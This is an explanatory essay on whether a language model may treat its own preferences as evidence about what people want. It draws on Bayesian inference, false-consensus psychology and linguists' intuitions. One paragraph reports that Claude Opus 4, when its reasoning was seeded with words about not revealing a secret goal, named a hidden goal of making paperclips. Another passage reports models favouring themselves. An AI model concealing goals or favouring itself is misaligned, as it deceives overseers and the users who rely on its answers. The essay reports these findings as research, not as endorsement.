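# When a language model may treat its own judgment as evidence about human preferences

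## The question and the argument to be tested

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text, much of it written by ordinary people for one another. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Much of an assistant's job is to judge what people would like, often with no survey to consult.

Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two lives most people would prefer. Life A is a happy life that is stable, safe, comfortable and pleasant. Life B is a meaningful life that has purpose and structure and makes full use of a person's abilities, but is less comfortable. When the same model has to choose for itself, it picks A nearly every time. This is its *leaning*, the option a model picks when someone asks for its own view without giving it a role to play or asking it to predict what other people would choose. The user did not ask for the model's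 leaning. Should it still affect the answer, and if so, by how much?

People do something similar when they guess what others want from what they want themselves, a habit psychologists call projection. A model can do this only if its choices reflect stable preferences rather than chance, and the evidence suggests they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found stable dispositions to choose some tasks over others, such as technical jobs over real estate, or explaining a concept over giving relationship advice. These dispositions were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. They concern kinds of work, and people may not share them, but they give a model preferences to consult when it guesses what people want.

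### How a model comes to lean

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model is given the opening of a document and has to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, code and forum conversations among these documents. A model that has only been through pretraining is called a *base model*.

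At this stage nobody asks the model for opinions, but it still learns about human preferences, because text about people is hard to predict without some understanding of what they want. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and David writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to represent the desires of both characters. Predicting a forum thread in which strangers argue about how to live also requires representing what they want. If most of them long for a quiet life, a model that predicts them well will have learned that.

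*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mostly refines one character, "the Assistant", out of the many that the model learned to imitate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, a leaning would be the choice of a character built largely from human material.

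Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step of training for a family of open models. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a "midtraining" stage then uses 100 billion tokens aimed at skills such as mathematics and code. Post-training follows, first with worked examples, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, which makes the pretraining text about 130 times larger.

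However, that ratio is a poor guide to each stage's influence, because post-training works directly on the assistant's replies, and a leaning is one of those replies. The stages also overlap. Olmo 3's midtraining data include instructions and step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so even the base model has learned from more than what people write of their own accord.

### Three requests that look alike

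A model asked "Which do you prefer?" will not always state a leaning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, asks Claude by default to keep its personal opinions on contested political topics, such as abortion, to itself. On those topics there may be no answer to consult, or only one that somebody has coaxed out of the model against its training.

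The prompt "Answer as a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio" asks a model for an imitation. In *silicon sampling*, researchers give a model the same survey many times, in the roles of many different described people, and pool the answers. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes three ways to assign a role: telling the model that it is a certain person, asking it to think of such a person, and staging an interview in which the person states the relevant facts. The choice of wording may change how the model portrays the person.

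"What share of people prefer A?" asks for a forecast about a population, and the reply is a *direct estimate*.

The same model can give quite different answers to these requests. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) used World Values Survey questions and data from 66 countries and regions. Models gave a single answer as a typical respondent from a country and, separately, stated the percentage of respondents who would choose each option. Averaged over three models, the single answer differed from the option with the highest stated percentage on 37 per cent of questions. When the prompt didn't name a country, the two still matched on only 56 per cent of questions for OLMo-3.1-32B, the most recent of the three models. That prompt told the model to "simulate an answer", so it was not quite the same as asking "which do you prefer?".

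Imitation and forecast also differ in accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and the questions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that pooled imitations from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had about twice the error of its forecasts (0.46 against 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match with the survey). Newer models have narrowed the gap on some material. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) found that sixteen imitated respondents from Claude Fable 5.2 were as accurate as the pooled answers of 22.0 randomly chosen people, and its direct estimate was as accurate as those of 23.2. For GPT-6.1-sol the figures were 16.0 and 20.3. Imitation can still go badly wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol played many different citizens answering policy questions in their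 original format, and the result missed the real population's share by an average of 31 points over seven items. On housing, 98.8 per cent of the imitated citizens put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7 per cent of the human respondents.

*Self-consultation* means that the model uses its leaning, which is its answer to "which do you prefer?", as evidence when it answers "what share of people prefer A?". It does not involve imitation. A direct estimate may already include some self-consultation, since we can't tell from a percentage how the model arrived at it.

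### What "people prefer" can mean

The *target population* is the people whose preferences are in question. It may be a nation, a group or a single user, and what it means to get the preferences right depends on which it is.

*An Infectious Silver Lining* cites survey figures for the two lives. Among almost 4,000 people in nine countries, between 50 and 70 per cent would describe their ideal life as happy and between 25 and 38 per cent as meaningful. The *majority's choice* is therefore the happy life, except where the figure is only 50 per cent, just short of a majority. The *population share*, the fraction who would choose a given option, is more informative, since shares of 51 and 95 per cent produce the same majority. It still doesn't determine *one person's choice*. If the share for A is 60 per cent and the model knows nothing else about the user's sister, a guess that she prefers A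 will be wrong four times in ten. The two options may also leave out what somebody wants most. According to *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, a substantial minority in several cultures would rather have a life full of novel and interesting experiences than either a happy or a meaningful one.

Human preferences can also mean *what people would choose after reflection*. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes the preferences that behaviour reveals from informed preferences, which a person would have if they were rational and informed. Behaviour is a misleading guide to informed preferences because people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and because people who have had little come to want less. The two kinds of preference also differ when people use AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026),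 truthfulness was the value that people requested most, but users still sometimes picked the answer with more errors.

An assistant has to consider preferences in more than one of these senses. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires and to the deeper goals behind them, and to accept a user's reliance on it where the person "would endorse" that reliance "on reflection". A model's leaning could predict preferences in one sense but not in another. For example, a model with a thoughtful, prudent character might lean towards what people endorse when they think it over, and for that reason misjudge what they pick. Comparing its predictions with a survey would reveal that error, but its success at predicting reflective preferences is much harder to check because hardly any survey records them. Even a correct estimate in any of these senses does not settle what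 the assistant ought to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats the preferences that developers elicit as information about what people care about, and argues that adding them up need not track welfare or goodness.

### When a leaning is evidence

The argument is easiest to state for the majority's choice, where the two rival hypotheses are that most people prefer A and that most people prefer B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out a Bayesian approach in which evidence supports a hypothesis according to how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, an online explainer, gives the example of a murder in which Professor Plum, if guilty, would have used a knife with probability 25 per cent, and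 Mrs White, if guilty, with probability 5 per cent. A knife wound therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of Plum.

A leaning towards A is thus evidence that most people prefer A only if the model would be less likely to lean that way were the majority for B. Say that, on questions of a certain kind, a model leans towards A in 60 per cent of the cases where the majority is for A, and in 40 per cent of the cases where it is for B. Starting from even odds:

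The odds that most people prefer A are 1 × (0.60 / 0.40) = 1.5, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

The gain is modest because the dependence is modest. If the two percentages were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the model's leaning, however strong, would not be evidence of what most people prefer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives a realistic example. In its experiments, models favoured the candidates and technologies associated with whichever model they currently identified as. If a user asks which of two assistants most people would rather have, and the model picks the one that bears its own name, it would have made the same choice whatever the majority thought. The ratio could also be below 1, and a model that reliably leaned against the majority would be informative if someone had discovered the pattern and reversed it.

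Self-consultation requires the model's pick to depend on people's preferences in the way a barometer's reading depends on air pressure. The reading is useful because it would have been different had the pressure been different, even though a barometer is not a sample of the weather. Similarly, the model does not have to resemble a randomly chosen person. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that it is deeply misleading to treat a model's responses as random draws from a human population. Survey answers are normally *exchangeable*, meaning that their order makes no difference to what one should infer from them, and Madden points to tests in which models' predictions failed a condition of this kind. A model that repeats the same leaning a hundred times should therefore not be counted as a hundred respondents.

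### The argument in four premises

1. **Origin.** The leaning depends on what people wrote about what they want.
2. **Coverage.** Those people resemble the target population.
3. **Preservation.** Post-training left that dependence intact.
4. **Added information.** The leaning carries information that the model's other evidence lacks.

Therefore the model should move its estimate of what people prefer towards its leaning, by an amount set by how well the premises hold.

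Both the premises and the conclusion are matters of degree. Developers who use a model's ratings in place of human ones rely on something close to this argument, usually without stating it.

A leaning that comes from the training text may still not reflect what people want, because text contains much besides its authors' wishes. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged this goal, and trace it to familiar depictions of AI. The opening words invited the answer, so the example is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it shows that a model's choice can come from human writing without matching anyone's wishes.

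When coverage fails, the model's judgment is still evidence about human preferences, but about the wrong people's. A leaning that accurately reflects people who write at length online may be a good guide to their preferences but not to their grandparents'.

The preservation premise depends partly on the developer. Askell and colleagues state that the constitution's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so one of Claude's leanings may come from a decision by a few authors at one company. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the short announcement of the work by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether post-training also gives models goals of their own, and whether longer and more intensive post-training will make them less like the characters they learned from text. Either would weaken the premise.

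The easiest premise to overlook is that the model's judgment must add information. The relevant likelihood ratio is the one that remains after the model has accounted for everything else it knows. If the model has the survey of almost 4,000 people, its own taste in lives should count for almost nothing. A charity, however, might have to choose between two drafts of a letter to donors whom nobody has polled. If the model's direct estimate gives draft A an 80 per cent chance of being the favourite, the odds are 4 to 1. If the model also leans towards A, and that leaning still has a ratio of 1.5 given the estimate, the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. But the estimate and the leaning come from the same network and the same text, and if the leaning only repeats the estimate, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 80 per cent. The results of Liu and colleagues give some reason to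 think that the overlap is incomplete. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the single answers and the stated percentages often disagreed about the most popular option, yet they came about equally close to the one that people actually favoured (0.748 against 0.765, on a scale where 1 is an exact match). However, the model gave those single answers on behalf of a country, and its own leaning might do worse.

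## Why a person's own answer is evidence about other people

When people guess what others want, they can draw on what they want themselves. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether doing so adds anything to what a person already knows or is a mistake. The debate produced an exact rule for how much one answer should count, and several experiments have tested whether people follow it.

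### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 320 Stanford undergraduates to imagine themselves in one of four situations. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there. You truthfully say that you do, and he then tells you that a crew has filmed your reply and asks you to sign a release so they can use it in a television commercial. Each student estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would sign estimated 75.6 per cent on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3 per cent. The pattern was the same in the other situations, which involved a group term paper, a speeding ticket and a referendum on space exploration. Across all four, students' estimates of how many peers would choose an option were 17 percentage points higher if they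 would choose it themselves than if they would not.

People may act differently when a choice has consequences, so Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated on average that 62 per cent of students would agree, while the 32 who refused estimated 33 per cent. In a separate questionnaire about traits, habits and expectations, students who chose an answer thought it was more common than other students did on 32 of 34 items. For example, students who preferred brown bread to white estimated on average that 52.5 per cent of students preferred brown, while those who preferred white estimated 37.4 per cent.

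People who hold a view estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do. This is called the *false consensus effect*. Researchers measure it by comparing the two groups' estimates, so they don't need to know how common the view really is. The effect can occur even when people know they are in the minority. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he probably finds the idea less odd than most people do. The effect is easy to reproduce. *False Consensus Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis that pooled 115 tests and found a moderate effect. Researchers now look for it in language models too.

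Ross and colleagues called it a bias because they thought it came from the way laypeople estimate how common a behaviour is. A professional would draw a proper sample, but laypeople rely on impressions, which are skewed towards their own choice. People mostly know others who resemble them. They find it easier to recall or imagine the behaviour they would choose, and they fill in the missing details of a situation in ways that make their own choice look natural. The students also tended to infer more about the character of somebody who chose differently, as though only an unusual person would do so.

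There was also a logical objection, which Krueger and Clement (1994) summarise in two parts in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*. First, one person is a tiny sample, which an estimator should ignore when other information is available. Second, if people who would sign the release and people who would refuse give different estimates, some of them must be wrong.

### A sample of one

People can be wrong without having reasoned badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made this point against the charge of bias in 1989, and *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates it with a bag of blue and red chips in unknown proportions. Two people each draw one chip, one blue and one red. Their best estimates of the proportion of blue chips now differ, so at least one must be wrong, but both people have used their evidence correctly. A single chip has to count as evidence, because if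 it didn't, neither would the next one, and by the same logic even a sample of 100,000 chips wouldn't change anyone's estimate.

Your own answer to a question is like one of these chips. A Stanford student who learned that the previous participant had agreed to wear the sign would then expect agreement to be slightly more common. Dawes asks why the student's own decision should be any less informative than that participant's. A person is more likely to hold a common view than a rare one, so finding that you hold a view is a reason to think it common. This is true in a group of any size because it doesn't depend on your answer changing the group's figures, though some of Dawes's colleagues accepted the argument only for very small groups, in which one person makes up a good part of the total.

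People can predict others less accurately when they disregard their own answers. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had people predict the attitudes of their spouse, their average fellow graduate student or the average married American consumer. He found that 65 per cent would have predicted better if they had given their own attitudes more weight. Even people who overestimated how much the target agreed with them could often have done better by relying more on their own attitudes, because they had trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently. Dawes describes a later study in which students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality test. They were quite accurate when their guess matched their own answer, but not at all accurate when they guessed that the majority would differ from them.

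### How much one answer should count

The size of a reasonable adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. Take the choice between the happy life, A, and the meaningful life, B. Ruth would choose A and Sam would choose B, and both have to estimate the population share for A, which we can call *p*. They do not know *p*, but they may find some values more plausible than others. A convenient way to write this down is the Beta distribution, which has two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives each possible value of *p* a plausibility proportional to

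p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The two numbers work like counts of people already observed. The larger they are, the less a new answer will shift the estimate. When *a* and *b* both equal 1, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Suppose Ruth and Sam start with the same *a* and *b*.

1. Before either consults their own preference, both estimate the share as a / (a + b).
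2. If the true share is *p*, the probability that Ruth herself prefers A is *p*. She does prefer A, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies the plausibility of each value by *p*. That raises the first exponent by one and turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + 1, b). Her new estimate is (a + 1) / (a + b + 1).
3. The probability that Sam prefers B is 1 − p, so he multiplies by that instead and arrives at Beta(a, b + 1). His estimate of the share for A is a / (a + b + 1).
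4. Subtracting Sam's estimate from Ruth's leaves 1 / (a + b + 1).

Under a uniform prior, Ruth should therefore estimate the share for A at 2/3, and Sam should estimate it at 1/3. Their estimates should differ by 33 points if both reason well and know nothing else about the population.

The gaps that Ross and colleagues found were mostly smaller than this. The formula gives their average of 17 points when *a* and *b* add up to about 5, which corresponds to background knowledge worth about five other people's answers. Real students may know roughly that much. Nisbett and Kunda (1985), in *Perception of Social Distributions*, asked students at the University of Michigan to estimate how 100 of their fellow students would answer questions about attitudes and behaviour. The typical student's guess at the average was as accurate as the answers of 3.57 randomly chosen students for attitudes and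 2 for behaviour. The two calculations measure slightly different things, but one more answer matters when background knowledge is worth only a few. The "Repent" sign result is harder to justify, because the estimates of students who agreed to wear the sign and those who refused differed by 40 points, more than a uniform prior allows. However, each group had only 20 students.

If the prior is right, the fraction 1 / (a + b + 1) is also the proportion by which using one's own answer reduces the expected squared error. In an example from Dawes, three people answer two yes-or-no questions. They know that the share who say yes is one third on one question and two thirds on the other, but not which is which. Someone who guesses one half for both has an average squared error of 1/36. Someone who guesses 5/9 for a question they answered with yes, and 4/9 for a question they answered with no, has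 an average squared error of 2/81, which is one ninth lower. The proper gap, 5/9 minus 4/9, is also one ninth. This is much less than under a uniform prior, because these people already know that the share is either one third or two thirds.

Other people's answers enter the formula in the same way. If Ruth and Sam hear from *n* randomly chosen people, each answer adds one to *a* or to *b*, and the proper difference between their estimates shrinks to 1 / (a + b + n + 1). The figures below assume a uniform prior and that everyone they hear from chooses A.

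| Number of others, all choosing A | Ruth's estimate for A | Sam's estimate for A | Proper difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 3 | 83% | 67% | 17 points |
| 20 | 96% | 91% | 4 points |

The difference depends only on how many other people answer, not on what they answer. After 20 answers, it should be about 4 points, even if those answers split evenly between A and B.

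### The assumption behind the rule

The derivation depends on step 2, where Ruth has the same probability *p* of preferring A as anybody else. This requires her answer to be exchangeable with everyone else's. She must have no reason to think that she is more or less typical on this question than any other member of the population.

A person's own answer can be evidence about other people even if she wasn't selected at random. In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, Vanberg (2019) imagines two tourists choosing between two foods that neither has seen before. A tourist who thinks one food looks better has no reason to suppose that the other tourist judges food differently, so he should expect the other to make the same choice. In Vanberg's model, two states of the world are equally likely, and each person's inclination matches the true state with the same probability.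 If that probability is 80 per cent, another person will share your inclination with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. The inference works because the tourists' tastes have a common source and neither tourist knows which food it makes people more likely to prefer. If a tourist already knew how popular each food was, his own preference would tell him nothing more about the other tourist's choice.

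Exchangeability fails when a person knows they are unusual in a relevant way. A longtime vegetarian, for example, should not estimate the popularity of steak from their own order. But people may also feel exceptional for a poor reason. Krueger and Clement point out that we know far more about ourselves than about others, so we do not seem to ourselves like a random draw. That extra knowledge does not show that our preferences are rare.

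Even when the assumption holds, the rule helps people on average but misleads some of them. Krueger and Clement give an example in which 70 per cent of film-goers like Actor A, 70 per cent like Actor B, 30 per cent like Actor C and 30 per cent like Actor D, and liking one actor has no bearing on liking another. Of the 16 possible combinations of likes and dislikes, the most likely is liking A and B and disliking C and D, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent. Four other combinations, such as liking A, B and C but not D, also correlate positively with the actors' popularity and have a probability of about 10 per cent each. Altogether, 65 per cent of film-goers have tastes that correlate positively with the actors' popularity. Only 8 per cent have tastes that correlate negatively, so the rule misleads them; this includes the fewer than 1 per cent who like only C and D.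 For another 18 per cent the correlation is zero. The remaining 9 per cent like all four actors or none, so their tastes do not separate the popular actors from the unpopular ones.

A film-goer in the 8 per cent minority cannot tell from her own tastes that she is in it. If she knows nothing else about the actors, her best policy, like everyone else's, is to assume that most people agree with her, even though that is wrong in her case.

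For the same reason, people in a minority tend to make larger errors than people in a majority. Suppose the true share for A is 70 per cent. Under a uniform prior, Ruth estimates 67 per cent and misses by 3 points, while Sam estimates 33 per cent and misses by 37, although he reasons the same way. The results from Ross and colleagues' stories are similar. In the story about voting for individual or group term papers, 80 per cent of students wanted individual papers. These students estimated that 67 per cent of their peers would agree, 13 points too low, while the minority estimated that 46 per cent would want individual papers, 34 points too low. The majority also came closer in the speeding ticket and space referendum stories, but in the supermarket story both sides missed by about 9 points.

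### The case that people project too much

Since some projection is justified, a gap between two groups' estimates cannot show that either group has projected too much. Krueger and Clement therefore compare each person's estimates with the real figures. They define a *truly false consensus effect* as a positive correlation between a person's own answers and their errors. Suppose a film-goer likes films A, B and C but not D, and reasonably assumes that most people share her tastes. In fact, 70 per cent of people like A, 70 per cent like B, 30 per cent like C and 30 per cent like D. If she estimates 80 per cent for each film she likes and 20 per cent for D, her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points. She overestimates the popularity of the films she likes and underestimates that of the one she dislikes, and the correlation is 0.66. If she had estimated 60 and 40 per cent instead, her errors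 would have been −10, −10, +30 and +10 points. The correlation would have been −0.17, which means that on balance she would have projected slightly too little.

This test is fair because correct weighting gives an average error of zero. In Dawes's case of three people and two questions, people who guess 5/9 and 4/9 make errors that cancel out exactly, both on the questions they answered yes and on those they answered no.

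Krueger and Clement first tried to remove the excess through training. They gave 122 students at Brown University 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and asked them to agree or disagree and later to estimate how many adults would agree. Some students read a warning that people's estimates lean towards their own answers, some saw the actual percentage after every estimate, some received both, and some received neither. The truly false effect averaged 0.16, and neither the warning nor the feedback reduced it. The students who received both showed the largest effect, at 0.22, though the differences between conditions could easily have been due to chance.

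In this experiment, projection also accounted for most of the students' slight accuracy. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.07 with the real percentages, which fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. But the students did not adjust how much they projected to how typical they were. Those whose answers were a good guide to popular opinion projected no more than those whose answers were a poor guide, so the students with unusual views overprojected the most.

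Part of that excess came from a failure of exchangeability, because the students treated themselves as typical American adults, whom undergraduates at Brown do not closely resemble. Agreement with the 40 statements averaged 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16 points. By Bayes' rule, typical adults who agreed with a statement should estimate its popularity about 10 points higher than those who disagreed (0.16² / (0.5 × 0.5)). The students' actual gap was about 11 points, close to the right size for typical adults. However, their own answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with popular opinion, compared with about 0.32 for a typical adult, so their gap should have been nearer 6 points.

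Another experiment compared the influence of a person's own answer with that of a stranger's. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", learned how one supposedly random earlier participant had responded, and gave a final estimate of the percentage of people who would agree. The student's own answer shifted the estimate by 21 points and the stranger's by less than 10, although each is a sample of one and the two should have had equal influence. Conflicting answers should have cancelled out, but students who agreed with the statement and learned that the stranger disagreed estimated 59 per cent, while students in the opposite position estimated 47 per cent. The students expected the stranger to project almost exactly as much as they did themselves, but did not correct their own estimates accordingly. Krueger and Clement concede that a person's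 own reaction comes to mind before they learn anyone else's, which may explain some of its greater influence.

The result hardest to reconcile with the Bayesian defence comes from a later study of the sandwich-board request. In it, 222 students read about the Stanford study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting 1, 3 and 20 of the participants, all of whom had agreed, and gave a new estimate each time. At the start, students who would have worn the sign themselves gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After 20 strangers the gap was still 14.9 points, when it should have been about 4. (Krueger and Clement use a benchmark of 4.55 points, from a slightly different calculation.) By the formula, fewer than two strangers should have been enough to narrow the gap from 19.8 to 14.9 points.

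It is less clear that the students gave their own answers too much weight. Those who would have worn the sign ended with an estimate of 67 per cent and the others with 52 per cent, when the strangers' answers alone should have taken both groups above 90. Both groups learned far too little from the strangers, but people are slow to learn from samples even when their own preferences are not involved. In a parallel test with 97 students and an urn of coloured chips, the average estimate after 20 blue chips in a row was 84 per cent, instead of the correct 95. Students in the sandwich-board test were slower still, but they had only imagined the strangers, were not paid to be accurate, and may have doubted that 20 students in a row would agree to something so embarrassing.

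### What happens when the other people are real

Engelmann and Strobel (2001) repeated the test with real participants and money in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*. They had groups of sixteen people make simple choices, such as between payment today and payment a month later with 10 per cent interest. In half of the rounds, each person then saw what four randomly selected members of the group had chosen, and estimated the choices of the rest for a reward. Participants gave their own choice less weight than the choices they had been shown.

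That study introduced money and good information together, so it could not separate their effects. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, kept the money constant and varied how people got the information. A computer assigned participants to groups of four without telling them who else was in their group. Each person decided whether to start a lottery that took 2 euros from every member and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. Participants then estimated how many of the twelve people in the other groups had chosen a lottery, and earned 15 euros if they were exactly right. Some were shown how many members of their own group had chosen one. Others saw only their own winnings and had to work out the number from those. For example, a player could end up with 16 euros only if the group had run exactly two lotteries.

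Among participants who saw the number on the screen, nine groups included both people who had chosen the lottery and people who had not. In seven of these, those who had chosen it gave lower estimates than those who had not, the reverse of a truly false consensus effect. Among participants who had to work out the number, there were ten such groups, and in all ten, those who had chosen the lottery gave higher estimates. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the problem is more that people overlook evidence they aren't shown directly than that they overrate themselves. Both versions paid the same, so payment alone does not prevent this.

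This explanation is incomplete, because the 20 strangers in the sandwich-board test were in plain view and the students still made little use of them. Attending to others also did not reliably improve the results. Of the 48 people who saw the number on the screen, 6 guessed exactly right, compared with 10 of the 48 who had to work it out. People may have paid too much attention to the explicit figure, since three other people are also a small sample.

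### How far projection should reach

People's estimates differ partly because they interpret the question differently. One person may picture the happy life as evenings with friends, and another as idle luxury. Each chooses based on that picture and expects others to make the same choice. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports four studies of this kind of misunderstanding. The false consensus effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation, and larger for a general version of a question than for a specific one. People who chose differently had also understood the options differently, and when the experimenters led them to understand the options in the same way, they tended to make the same choice. A person's answer is therefore good evidence about how others would choose if they understood the options the same way, but predicting their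 actual choices also requires allowing for other ways they might read the question.

How strongly a person's own answer counts as evidence depends on the population as well as the question. People project less onto groups to which they do not belong. Robbins and Krueger (2005), in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups*, found this across the studies they reviewed, and Riketta and Sacramento (2008), in *They cooperate with us*, describe statistically non-significant projection onto such groups as a common finding. Some reduction is right, because an outsider's answer is not exchangeable with the members' answers, but it can still be informative if the two groups' preferences are correlated. Suppose Ruth is equally uncertain about the share of people who prefer A in her own country and in a neighbouring one, and thinks that the two shares have a correlation of 0.5. Her own preference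 should then shift her estimate for the neighbours half as far as her estimate for her compatriots.

A person's own answers can also be negatively correlated with other people's. In Hoch's study, 63 per cent of those predicting the attitudes of American consumers projected too much, compared with 16 per cent of those predicting their fellow students' attitudes and 24 per cent of those predicting their spouses'. According to Dawes, the business students' answers in the study were negatively correlated with the consumers', so any projection was too much. People can easily overlook that they belong to an unusual part of a population. Zubrod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which lobbyists and journalists, whose work depends on knowing what the public thinks, systematically saw their own views reflected in public opinion.

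Projection is therefore warranted or excessive depending on how much weight a person gives their own answer. That answer should count as much as the answer of one randomly chosen member of the population, or less if there is reason to think the person is unlike that population. Its influence should fade as other evidence comes in. When Ruth and Sam know nothing about other people's ideal lives, they can reasonably disagree by 33 points about how many would choose the happy one. Seeing 20 random answers should bring their estimates to within about 4 points of each other, and a random survey of 4,000 people should bring them to within a fortieth of a point.

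## What kind of evidence a model's answer could be

Ruth's preference for the happy life was some evidence about her compatriots because she is one of them. A language model is not a member of any such population, so it cannot count its own answer as one more from the group. Its answer may still be evidence for some other reason, and that reason determines how strong the evidence is and where it is likely to mislead.

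A judgment can be evidence about other people in four ways. The person judging may be a *member* of the group, so her answer is one sample from it. She may be *built like* the others, and work out how they would react by imagining herself in their place. She may be *competent* in a practice they all share, as a native speaker is in a language. Or the judgment may be a *summary* of what many people think, like a restaurant's star rating. Several of these often apply to a person's judgment at once. A model is clearly not a member of the group, but whether the other three apply to it needs closer examination.

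### Being built like other people

When a man at a bus stop checks his watch, sighs and looks up the road, anyone watching concludes that he wants the bus to come. His behaviour alone doesn't prove this, since he could be enjoying the wait. We rule that out because we know what we would want if we were acting like that. We are usually right, because people use much the same mental processes to understand themselves and one another. The method works less well across cultures, but even there people have bodies, needs and fears in common.

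A model doesn't grow old, so if a user asks whether most people would accept a stressful job in return for five more years of life, it can't find out by imagining itself tired or dying. It can describe how a tired or dying person would feel, just as the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could continue the story of Linda and David, but it learned to do so from what people wrote. Training may have given models internal mechanisms that resemble human ones, but that would need separate evidence, whereas people can start from their shared biology. Until there is such evidence, a model's ability to imagine other people's reactions is only as good as the human writing it learned from.

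### Being competent in a shared practice

Philosophers have argued about whether a competent speaker needs a survey to say how people talk. The dispute began with the word "voluntary". Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought people ordinarily use it only for actions that ought not to be done. His colleague J. L. Austin pointed out that we can make a gift voluntarily. Hansen's *Must We Measure What We Mean?* describes the logician Benson Mates's 1958 response. Mates saw little hope of agreement in a larger sample if two Oxford professors disagreed about an everyday word, and he wanted philosophers to study how people actually use such words. He added that even careful authors often misreport how they themselves speak.

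Cavell replied the same year in *Must We Mean What We Say?*. He argued that native speakers do not generally need evidence for what people say in their language, because "they are the source of such evidence". A linguist who wants to describe English has to begin with what English speakers say. A speaker who is unsure can check with another speaker, but does not need to every time. By contrast, if Cavell lived in Munich and knew German fairly well, he would have to guess at the right expression or ask his landlady.

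Cavell's critics Jerry Fodor and Jerrold Katz answered that speaking a language is different from making claims about how people speak it. Hansen gives the example of people the linguist William Labov met in Philadelphia, who said they never used "anymore" to mean "nowadays" and then used it that way. Hansen concludes that the evidence supports neither Mates's general doubt nor Cavell's general confidence. Speakers' judgments about whether a sentence sounds acceptable are a good guide to other speakers' judgments, but their judgments about what a word refers to may not be.

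In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) compared linguists' judgments of which sentences are acceptable with those of 936 people with no special training. They took a random sample of nearly 150 pairs of sentence types from articles published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. In each pair, such as "Ginny remembered to have brought the beer" and "Ginny remembered to bring the beer", a linguist had judged one sentence worse than the other, usually without running a formal experiment. The results agreed with the published judgments about 95 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of just over 5 points. Other analyses of the data gave figures between 85 and 99 per cent.

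This is a strong result for the informal method, even though random guessing would get the direction right in half the pairs and some linguists had probably consulted colleagues. However, it covers only American English and the simplest kind of judgment, which made up about half of the English examples in the journal. English speakers also agree more about grammar than about how to live.

In a 1998 book, Frank Jackson defended a similar step for concepts such as knowledge and free action. *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a Harvard course handout, sets out his argument. Philosophers who want an audience have to mean by "knowledge" what other people mean, so they need to find out what other people would count as knowledge. They may consult their own intuitions if they have good reason to think these are typical, and Jackson believed they often have such reason. He favoured opinion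 polls where necessary, but thought that a philosopher who tries out an example on a class of students is already doing some fieldwork.

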